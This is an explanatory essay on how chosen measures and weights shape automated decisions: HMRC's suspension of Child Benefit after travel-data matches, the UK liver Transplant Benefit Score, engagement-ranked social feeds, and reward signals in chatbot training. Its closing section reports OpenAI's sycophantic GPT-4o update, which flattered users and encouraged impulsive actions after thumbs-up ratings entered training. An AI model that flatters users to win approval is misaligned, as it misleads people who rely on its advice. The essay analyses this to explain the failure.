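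The categories also don't quite record where people live. HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't reply, and its two categories account for every enquiry in the pilot, so the ineligible 61% evidently includes people who never answered. Some of them may have been living in Britain and missed the letter or given up on replying. In the rollout, some emigrants may have been cleared over the phone. Most overpayments arise because claimants haven't told HMRC about a change in their lives, so "ineligible" doesn't mean fraudulent.

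Press reports gave very different figures again, largely because HMRC settled the easy cases first. It could clear someone in a single phone call or payroll search, but it took months to conclude that someone wasn't entitled. These are the totals that Marks later gave the committee:

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
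| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

In mid-January, GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* reported that HMRC had confirmed only about 5% of cases as non-compliant. That percentage was based on all enquiries, including thousands still open, and within weeks the number of claimants found ineligible had grown about eightfold. The number fell slightly between February and July, as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

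The 71% is harder to explain because it matches the 17,000 cases in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, while HMRC's final count of eligible claimants is only about 14,400. HMRC may have restored some payments before confirming that the claimant was eligible. If both counts are right, it later decided against at least 2,500 of those people, so a restored payment wasn't proof that the suspension was a mistake. The National Audit Office gave a much lower figure in a press notice, which said that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost their payments without warning. That figure corresponds to the 8,829 people cleared after an enquiry and leaves out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also stopped.

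### When suspending first is worth it

An official with a match can suspend the payment while asking for proof, or ask first and suspend only if no good answer comes. Let p be the probability that the claimant is ineligible. Let L be the loss that HMRC avoids by suspending an ineligible claim at once, and H the harm to an eligible family of going without the money until HMRC restores it. By the earlier threshold rule, suspending first is justified only if p × L > (1 − p) × H, so the harm has to stay below a limit:

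H < L × p / (1 − p).

For every £100 that immediate suspension saves on an ineligible claim, the tolerable harm to each eligible family is £156 at the pilot's p of 0.61 and £61 at the first rollout's p of 0.38.

The result also depends on what L includes. HMRC puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million, from an estimated 9,500 ineligible claims. That is about £6,300 a claim, or more than four years of payments for one child. But HMRC would eventually end those claims whether or not it suspended payments first. Suspending first saves only the payments that would have gone out while HMRC waited for a reply. If families get four weeks to reply, L for a family with one child is four weeks of benefit at £27.05 a week, or £108.

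| Claimants | p | Limit on H, as a multiple of L | Limit on H if L is £108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, after the payroll check | 0.61 | 1.56 | £169 |
| First rollout, leaving out the payroll cases | 0.49 | 0.96 | £104 |
| First rollout, as HMRC ran it | 0.38 | 0.61 | £66 |
| First rollout, Northern Ireland only | 0.10 | 0.11 | £12 |

Setting L at £6,300 would put the limit at about £9,900 in the pilot and £3,900 in the first rollout, so almost any hardship would look tolerable. An analyst who attributes the whole saving to immediate suspension will therefore approve it far too easily.

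The £108 is a rough estimate. It should be lower if HMRC can recover the overpayment later, and higher if people who would ignore a letter respond when their money stops. H is harder to estimate. It includes an overdraft charge, a missed bill or weeks of worry, but not the paperwork, which the family would face either way, or the benefit itself, since HMRC backdated the payments. H may be almost nothing for a comfortable household, but could easily exceed £66 for a parent with no savings.

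HMRC also did not have to treat everyone with a match alike. For a parent with a current British job, p was low, and the payroll check could find such parents before HMRC stopped their money. HMRC justified immediate suspension by the high rate of ineligible claims in the pilot, but then removed the payroll check, which had helped to produce that rate.

### What the performance measures left out

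HMRC tracked how many claims it found non-compliant, what share of the cases it opened these made up, and the losses it had prevented. The return of 14 to 1 is projected savings divided by HMRC's own costs. Neither figure changes when a claimant goes a week without money or spends an evening looking for old boarding passes, so the objective in effect gave these harms a weight of zero. The measures also couldn't show how many emigrants the matching had missed.

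HMRC had no targets for how claimants experienced the process. It had counted more than 22,500 calls from them by February 2026, but could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average for their payments to resume. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some families whose payments stopped in October were still waiting at New Year.

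HMRC cites the low level of complaints, and the £3,200 in total compensation paid to 51 people by April 2026, as evidence that the harm was limited. The complaints figure covers all of HMRC's Child Benefit compliance work, so it doesn't show how many complaints were about this scheme. Compensation went only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and HMRC says the number of payments depends largely on the number of complaints. A parent who borrowed from a relative for six weeks and was relieved to get the money back would probably not have complained or received compensation.

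Before the rollout, HMRC expected that the eligible claimants affected would face a "small additional administrational burden" and make up less than 1% of all recipients. The second estimate was correct, since 14,156 families are about 0.2% of 6.9 million. But 59% of the people suspended were eligible, and this is the share that bears on whether to suspend. Briefly's *HMRC accepted 'tolerable' risk of harm in child benefit fraud crackdown*, a summary of documents released under freedom of information law, reports that HMRC judged the risk of wrongly flagging families to be remote, although 46% of the pilot's matches had been wrong. That percentage agrees with the auditors' count.

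### HMRC's defence and the auditors' view

HMRC argued that it was restricting its enquiries to people with an identified risk, and that the alternative was to make every claimant reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. That would put a small burden on millions of families to find a few thousand. It also argued that the law let it suspend a payment when eligibility was in doubt, and that it already did so in similar, smaller exercises. These are reasonable arguments for using the travel data, but weaker ones for suspending payments before hearing from claimants, because HMRC could have written to the same 23,794 people and kept paying them for another month.

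HMRC can also claim to have reacted quickly. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it had brought back a payroll check, set up a dedicated phone team, apologised and given claimants four more weeks to reply. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

The National Audit Office thinks the pilot showed that travel records can identify ineligible claims, and it urges HMRC not to let the experience put it off trying new methods. It blames the way HMRC managed the change from pilot to rollout. An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme, that staff at too low a level had made the main decisions, and that nobody had formally assessed the risks. Dunton reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, was harsher, calling the rollout "cavalier".

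HMRC expected to save £128 million in the first year from about 20,500 ineligible claims, but it saved £60 million from fewer than half that number. Halting new enquiries caused part of the shortfall. When the auditors reported, HMRC had not yet worked out the extra cost of correcting the process, so the 14 to 1 ratio was still a projection from the pilot.

### Asking before suspending

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and now writes to people before suspending their payments, instead of after. Staff first check payroll records, then send a letter giving people at least a month to reply. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends payments and gives them another month before deciding whether to end the claim. It has also shortened the first form, cut the required proofs from four to two and, since April, accepted documents online.

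The Home Office has also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight data used for matching. HMRC's matching now excludes children born after the absence, and claimants in Northern Ireland whose trip was to Ireland. At first HMRC excluded Northern Ireland's other travellers too, but it included them again in April because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. This suggests that journeys through Ireland had caused most of the problems in Northern Ireland.

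HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from the second half of April, and a separate team checked every case. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100, more than twice as many as those rates would have produced, so it had sped up. It had closed only about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the claimants in the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout.

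That comparison may make the new process look better at targeting than it is. The second rollout removes payroll cases before counting, and counted the same way, the first rollout's rate was already about 49%. The second rollout's early cases may also be unrepresentative, as they were in the first, when the share of closed cases found ineligible rose from 8% in December to 41% in February. The clearer gain is that eligible people who answer the first letter in time no longer lose any payments.

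Marks also told the committee that he expects the scheme to save less than the estimate of about £350 million made in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period for absences. In 2025 it lengthened the period fivefold without noticing. This time it proposes safeguards, such as excluding absences that predate the claim and not investigating the same person again for the same absence.

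## Liver transplants: a benefit score that stops counting at five years

Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has determined which patient gets the first offer of most livers donated after brain death in the UK. For each adult on the national waiting list, it estimates how much longer the person would live with the liver than without a transplant, and the person with the largest difference comes first. The estimate covers only five years. The score's designers chose this limit mainly because longer records weren't readily available, whereas HMRC arrived at its five-year search period by accident. A transplant may give a 30-year-old several more decades of life, but the years after the fifth don't raise her score.

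### How the score works

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, offered each liver to a hospital in the donor's region. Doctors there gave it to the patient they judged most in need, with the help of UKELD, a score of liver disease severity based on a few blood tests. The new scheme offers livers to named patients anywhere in the country. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page, this should increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

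Some livers are allocated without the score. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and people who need several organs have priority. If the donor died because their heart stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 4,924 transplants after brain death and 1,699 after circulatory death in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

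NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as

TBS = M2 − M1,

where M2 is the patient's predicted survival over five years with this donor's liver, and M1 is their predicted survival over five years on the waiting list. Some explanations describe these as chances of being alive at the five-year mark, but published scores are in days, out of a possible 1,826. Let a(d) be the probability that the patient is alive d days from now with the transplant, and b(d) the probability without it. Then

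TBS = [a(1) − b(1)] + [a(2) − b(2)] + … + [a(1826) − b(1826)].

If a patient has a 90% chance of being alive on day 1,000 with the liver and a 30% chance without it, that day adds 0.6 to the score. Day 1,827 adds nothing, whatever the probabilities, because it falls after the five-year limit. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, so the ranking changes from one liver to the next.

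### Need, survival or benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group in 2013 to compare ways of offering livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals. Doctors could give a liver to the patient in greatest need, to the one who would live longest after the transplant, or to the one who would gain the most extra life from it.

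Three invented patients show how much the choice matters. The figures are the years each can expect to live out of the next five.

| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Cara | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Ranking by need puts Ann first, then Ben, then Cara. Ranking by survival after the transplant reverses that order, and ranking by benefit puts Ben first, then Ann, then Cara.

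Most countries rank patients by need, which is easy to explain and keeps deaths on the waiting list low, although the sickest patients may not live as long with their new livers. Ranking by survival after transplant gets the most use from each liver, but it leaves the sickest to wait, and doctors find that survival hard to predict. Ranking by benefit is a compromise between the two, though the British Liver Trust notes that benefit is the hardest goal to check. The working group recommended ranking by benefit in November 2014. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the simulations behind that choice, which compared allocation by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between them. The simulations used patients whose records had not been used to build the models, and allocation by the difference gave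 the best results.

In practice, though, the score ranks patients mostly by need. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most groups of patients have an expected survival with a transplant of about 4.5 of the five years. If Ann, Ben and Cara could all expect 4.5 years, their gains would be 4.2, 3.5 and 1.9 years, so ranking them by gain would give the same order as ranking them by need. Such similar survival figures are likely because doctors list only people they expect to live at least five years after a transplant, and a measure that ends at five years can't do much to distinguish between them.

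### Why older patients score higher

In 2024, researchers published a study of how age affects the score, based on patients the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data and calculated the score's predictions. They compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49. The two groups were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease, one of which, UKELD, had a median of 56 in both groups.

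| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Second row minus first | 1,336 | 712 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences needn't equal the difference between two medians. In both rows, the older group's benefit is nearly double the younger group's. Of the 624-day gap in the third row, 598 days come from predicted survival on the waiting list and only 26 from survival after the transplant.

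The cap on M2 makes that gap very hard for a younger patient to close. Someone with 861 expected days without a transplant can score at most 965, well below the older group's median of 1,317, even if the operation is certain to succeed and she would live another 40 years.

The researchers found that some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their UKELD was below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. In a Financial Times investigation that Narayanan and colleagues discuss, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, claimed that patients under 45 could not score high enough however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest that reaching such a score is much harder for them, but not impossible.

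In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". When the developers described the scheme's limitations in 2024, they mentioned the cap but, as Narayanan and colleagues observe, not its effect on younger patients.

### Changing the horizon

A longer horizon would not necessarily help younger patients. Suppose a 62-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 15 with one, while a 35-year-old would live three years without and 35 with. These figures are invented, and they are treated as certain to keep the arithmetic simple.

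| Horizon | Years gained by the 62-year-old | Years gained by the 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 0 |
| 5 years | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years | 9 | 7 |
| 17 years | 14 | 14 |
| 25 years | 14 | 22 |
| 40 years | 14 | 32 |

Doubling the horizon from five years to ten leaves the older patient ahead by the same two years. As long as both patients would outlive the horizon with a transplant, each score is the horizon minus the time the patient would live without one, so the patient who would die sooner without a transplant ranks first. The 35-year-old overtakes only when the horizon exceeds 17 years, because the older patient's gain stops growing once the horizon reaches 15. Real survival is uncertain, and some older patients would die within ten years of a transplant, so lengthening the horizon would start to help younger patients at somewhat shorter horizons than this example suggests.

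With a 40-year horizon, the younger patient's score is more than twice the older patient's. Choosing any horizon therefore in effect decides how much age counts, even if the horizon was chosen because it suited the available data.

This comparison also leaves out a reason to treat the older patient first. The score measures each patient's gain against never having a transplant, but the alternative to this liver is often waiting for the next one. If another suitable liver arrives in 18 months, giving the first to the 62-year-old saves both patients, while giving it to the 35-year-old means the 62-year-old dies after a year. But sicker people keep joining the list, so a younger patient may stay behind them until she is just as sick, or too sick for surgery.

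### Thin data on life without a transplant

Because so much of the age gap comes from M1, its accuracy matters a great deal. The Edinburgh researchers warn that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate. Their study examined the score's predictions, so it can't show whether older patients would really die that much sooner. They might, even with the same blood results as younger patients, since a 65-year-old may be frailer than a 30-year-old.

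NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper explains why M1 is hard to estimate. The original version used 4,827 registrations from 2006 to 2012, when doctors generally gave livers to those in greatest need. Patients therefore often had a transplant just as their risk of death was rising, and a model that ignored this would make waiting look safer than it is. This is another example of decision dependency. To correct for it, the statisticians gave more weight to similar patients who had not had a transplant, but the resulting estimates had wide margins of error.

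Narayanan and colleagues criticise the five-year cap as a choice based on the available data instead of the scheme's purpose. That criticism is fair for M2, but M1 already had little data for the last three of those five years, because few people are still waiting for a transplant after two years.

The first version also assigned everyone registered after 2012 to a baseline year, which was 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer. The statisticians later found that predicted survival varied greatly with the year they chose.

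### Cancer patients and an implausible prediction

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter by Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two colleagues, appeared in The Lancet in March 2023. All three named authors also worked on the Edinburgh age study. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary of the letter, M1 predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. Because longer predicted survival on the list lowers the score, the scheme rarely allocated livers to cancer patients in its first three years.

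The cause is probably that the two groups had separate models. The original cancer model used 660 complete records, against 3,859 for other patients, and the cancer patients' livers generally worked better. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per litre, compared with 57 for the other patients. Each model may have described its own group reasonably well, but the scheme combined their predictions into one ranking. The fault was hard to see by reading either formula, but became clear when researchers ran simulated patients through both, much as changing one entry in the pneumonia models would have exposed the asthma rule.

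A reader outlined the replies to the letter in a comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues. Raj and co-authors replied that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. Qu and Schmelzle objected that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. Recurrence may be a good reason to give some of these patients lower priority, but it belongs in M2, the prediction of survival after a transplant. It doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen their predicted survival without a transplant.

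### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues compared national records from before and after the scheme began and found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years (p < 0.0001). Patients also survived longer from the day they joined the list (p = 0.005), and survival after transplants did not get worse. The Edinburgh researchers accept that short-term deaths on the list fell, and add that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and that death rates became more even across ages. This suggests that older patients had previously been more likely to die while waiting, as M1 predicts.

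The improvement looks less secure over a longer period. In the three years before the change, 10% to 11% of new patients died or became too ill to stay on the list within a year. In the ninety-month review, the yearly figure since then ranges from 6% to 12%. These are raw percentages, and they cover the pandemic, when several centres closed for a time. The share of patients who got a transplant within a year also varied, from 59% to 74%, so the number of available livers may have affected deaths as much as the ranking did.

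It is also unclear how much the score contributed to the early results. National sharing began at the same time and could have saved lives by sending livers to very sick patients in regions with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gain came from national sharing, better assessment of need, or both.

### What each side values

Counting deaths on the waiting list gives the death of a 65-year-old the same weight as that of a 30-year-old. People who think every patient has an equal claim to survive the next few years will see the narrower gap between age groups as a success. They might also welcome the cap, since it stops a patient's remaining years from deciding their place in the queue.

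Many of the critics care about how many years of life a person loses by dying. The group that objected in 2015 argued that younger people lose more years, and that long waits do more damage to careers and families that are only beginning. The scheme's stated aim of gaining more years of life supports their objection, because a score that ignores everything after year five is a poor measure of those gains. Lower waiting-list mortality is evidence about need, so it doesn't resolve the objection.

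Trivedi also told the Financial Times that younger patients tend to have been born with liver disease or to have developed it as children, while older patients more often became ill through drinking or other choices. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to set the penalty for having drunk alcohol. The score gives no weight to how patients became ill, which avoids that argument but still amounts to a position that the cause should not count.

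Patients also object that the score leaves out what life is like while they wait. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to include quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, described waiting over three years, unable to work and doing little but sleep on the sofa. The formula counted each of those days as a full day of survival, which made the benefit of a transplant look smaller.

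### Revisions and a review

NHS Blood and Transplant agreed in November 2019 to examine new estimates, partly because cancer patients were getting so few offers. A working group ran 14 simulations and compared them with real transplants from the scheme's first full financial year. It added patients registered up to 2016, placed new patients with the most recent group instead of the earliest, and dropped factors that were not statistically significant. For the years with little data, the group consulted other registries and adopted a simulated survival curve that it considered clinically realistic, so M1 now depends partly on the group's judgement about what would happen to patients who almost never wait that long.

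The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in two of the scheme's committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being a hospital inpatient on the score to zero for patients without cancer, although the data had linked inpatient status to survival. For eight days in September 2019, an untested alteration introduced with new kidney and pancreas schemes unintentionally affected how many patients appeared in the ranking.

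None of these revisions changed the five-year cap. Reviewers then formally considered whether to keep the scheme. In April 2025, the patient organisations asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age and, now that longer records existed, to put more emphasis on years gained after the fifth. They also wanted independent experts to check the calculation and NHS Blood and Transplant to explain it clearly. The Financial Times had described how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, found out by accident that the score existed. When she asked for an explanation, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She learned how it treated age by trying a web calculator that a surgeon and his team had built.

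The review's draft recommendations went further than adjusting the cap. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of 29 September 2025 describes a proposed score based on need, with measures of quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD. The draft also proposed an appeals process, extra points for some diagnoses, a tool for calculating scores and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. It backed these changes but complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place. PSC Support wants centres to keep control of livers donated after circulatory death until a new system has proved fair, because doctors have used these livers to help patients whom the current score disadvantages.

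A score based on need would not count younger patients' later decades of life, but it would help them by removing the advantage that older age now brings. If older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same UKELD score, deaths on the waiting list could become less equal again. Whether people would accept that to help younger patients depends on their values.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that the review committee has finished its work and that the scheme is moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe, who co-wrote both the Lancet letter and the Edinburgh age study, is one of the score's published critics and is now helping to replace or repair it. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's web page still listed the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

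### Finding the weights in American policy

The American transplant network has tried to express its weights as numbers before changing its system. It sorts liver candidates into classes by urgency, distance from the donor and other factors, then ranks the people within each class, so a very sick candidate in a lower class can rank behind a less urgent one in a higher class. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the network, wanted to replace the classes with a single points total, an approach called continuous distribution. This would require it to decide how many points to give each factor.

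To provide a starting point, Wood, Paquin and Tilley (2023), in *A Revealed Preference Analysis to Develop a Composite Score*, worked out the weights implied by the existing rules. They took the rankings the network's computer had produced in 2021 and looked for the points formula that best reproduced them, rather than asking people what the weights should be. For most adult donors, they had 12,171 rankings, averaging about 4,550 candidates each.

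Urgency mattered most. The network measures it with the MELD score, which runs from 6 to 40 for adults. The researchers therefore converted other factors into the same unit. The table shows how many MELD points each was worth for two groups of donors, excluding those who died because their hearts stopped.

| Difference between candidates | Donor aged 18 to 69 | Donor under 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Same blood type as the donor, not just a compatible one | 22.1 points | 32.8 points |
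| Candidate under 18 | 2.7 points | 28.5 points |
| 1,000 nautical miles closer | 1.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 100 more days at the same urgency | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |

A patient can see from this table that being under 18 counts for about ten times as much when the donor is a young child, and can ask whether it should. British patients had no such table for the Transplant Benefit Score, though one could easily have shown how age affected the score.

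The figures are approximate. In the typical ranking for adult donors, the points formula put about 87% of pairs of candidates in the same order as the real rules did. The weight for distance is also rounded to a single digit, so for adult donors 1,000 miles could be worth from about 0.6 to 1.9 points. Weights recovered from old rankings show only what the old policy did. The large figure for blood type, for instance, may be a side effect of how the classes were arranged rather than a number anyone chose. The formula also has no term for survival after a transplant, so it can't help decide how many years of future life an allocation score should count.

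The change to a points system is unfinished. UNOS's *Liver & Intestinal Organ Transplantation Committee* page lists continuous distribution as a current project, with an update dated summer 2024.

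## Feeds and chatbots: momentary reactions used to measure what serves the user

The liver score counts five years of a patient's life, but the programs that fill social media feeds and train chatbots learn largely from what people do within seconds or minutes of reading something. If someone clicks, replies or presses a thumbs-up button, the designers assume that the person wanted the post or answer, or that it did them good. Companies can record these reactions accurately, but the assumption can still be wrong, because people also linger over posts they wish they hadn't seen and thank advisers whose advice turns out badly.

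### Why companies count reactions

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, around 42 million people use Twitter (now X) each day. They write roughly 400 million posts, and each person reads only a few hundred of them. Social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they want to keep users entertained and on the site. But that goal doesn't determine which of two posts a computer should put first.

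*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking program Twitter used in April 2023, which predicted whether a user would engage with a post in any of ten ways, such as replying to it, reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Programs of this kind give each type of engagement a weight and rank posts by the weighted total.

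Users supply reactions all day without being asked, and the company can use them almost immediately. Some platforms also ask people whether they liked a particular post and factor the answers into the ranking. But few people answer, so engagement still affects the ranking most.

Economic theory also offers some support for using reactions as a measure. Economists often trust "revealed preferences", meaning what people do, over "stated preferences", meaning what they say. Someone might tell a survey that he wants documentaries and then watch cookery contests every night. People may also give the answer they think the questioner hopes to hear. The theory is more convincing for a considered purchase than for a two-minute pause over an infuriating post.

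### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and her co-authors tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's mood, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see others like it. They also rated the slant and hostility of political tweets.

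Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people choose to follow, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in both feeds. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

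| Readers' judgement | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

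Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so by that measure the ranking worked. Users also slightly preferred its tweets overall, but they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the newest ones. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because an unpleasant feed ought to drive people away. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

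The obvious fix is to rank by what people say they want. The researchers simulated this by scoring each person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

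The researchers got better results when they broke ties between equally scored tweets by favouring those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. It also added a value that the users hadn't been asked about.

These simulations used a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. A platform searching millions of posts might find more civil opponents whom people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they reacted to single tweets at one moment. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking had no significant effect on dislike of the other party up to three months after the experiment began. But people may learn to write whatever the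 ranking rewards, a form of Goodhart's law. Such posts would fill the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds would understate the ranking's influence.

### When a reply counts for more than a like

A user who dislikes a post may reply to say so, and the program counts the reply as engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found signs that this matters. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and asked the users about values such as tradition or caring for others. A language model then identified the values each post expressed.

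People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the match between a person's values and the posts available from those accounts averaged 0.30. But the match with the values the ranking promoted was −0.15, so the ranking tended to favour posts at odds with what people said they cared about. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second round of the study found a similar mismatch for Democrats but a very slight positive match for Republicans.

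Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies barely matched them, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions the researchers recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If each reply counted 27 times and every other reaction once, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total.

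This could produce another case of decision dependency. A user argues with a post, the ranking shows her more posts like it, and she finds more to argue with. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this cycle explains the gap between the parties, because posts expressing Republican values attracted more engagement across the site and Democrats had more to object to. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't change the weight on replies. The data on users' own reactions are also limited to 961 events and 149 people.

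### How thumbs-up ratings entered ChatGPT's training

Chatbot developers face the same choice of weights. ChatGPT users could rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days later, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

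A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains such updates. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts and several reward signals score the answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The objective function is the weighted combination of these signals, and the weights shape how the finished model behaves.

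The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

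An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks ChatGPT about his plan to put his savings into a café. A candid answer points out that the rent is higher than the likely takings, while a flattering answer praises his courage and mentions the rent in passing. One reward signal scores quality, and gives the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. Another predicts the user's approval, and gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on quality, the total reward is

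R = w × quality + (1 − w) × approval.

| Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.820 | 0.660 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.772 | 0.696 |
| 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.676 | 0.768 |

The answers are the same in every row. The candid answer's total minus the flattering answer's is 0.7w − 0.4, so the flattering answer scores higher once w falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. Suppose two engineers each propose a change that moves 0.12 of the weight from quality to approval. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so both pass when tested separately. Together they put the flattering answer ahead, and training will then make flattery more common.

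The weights also matter more for some questions than others. If the user asks about a quarrel with his sister, there may be little evidence for judging quality, and the flattering answer might score 0.60 on quality against 0.62 for the other. With the same approval scores as before, the flattering answer then gets the higher total whenever approval has more than about 5% of the weight. Ratings could therefore have the most influence on personal questions, where nobody can look up the right answer. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

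### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of abilities such as maths and coding, and of behaviour in conversation, generally looked good. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used ChatGPT.

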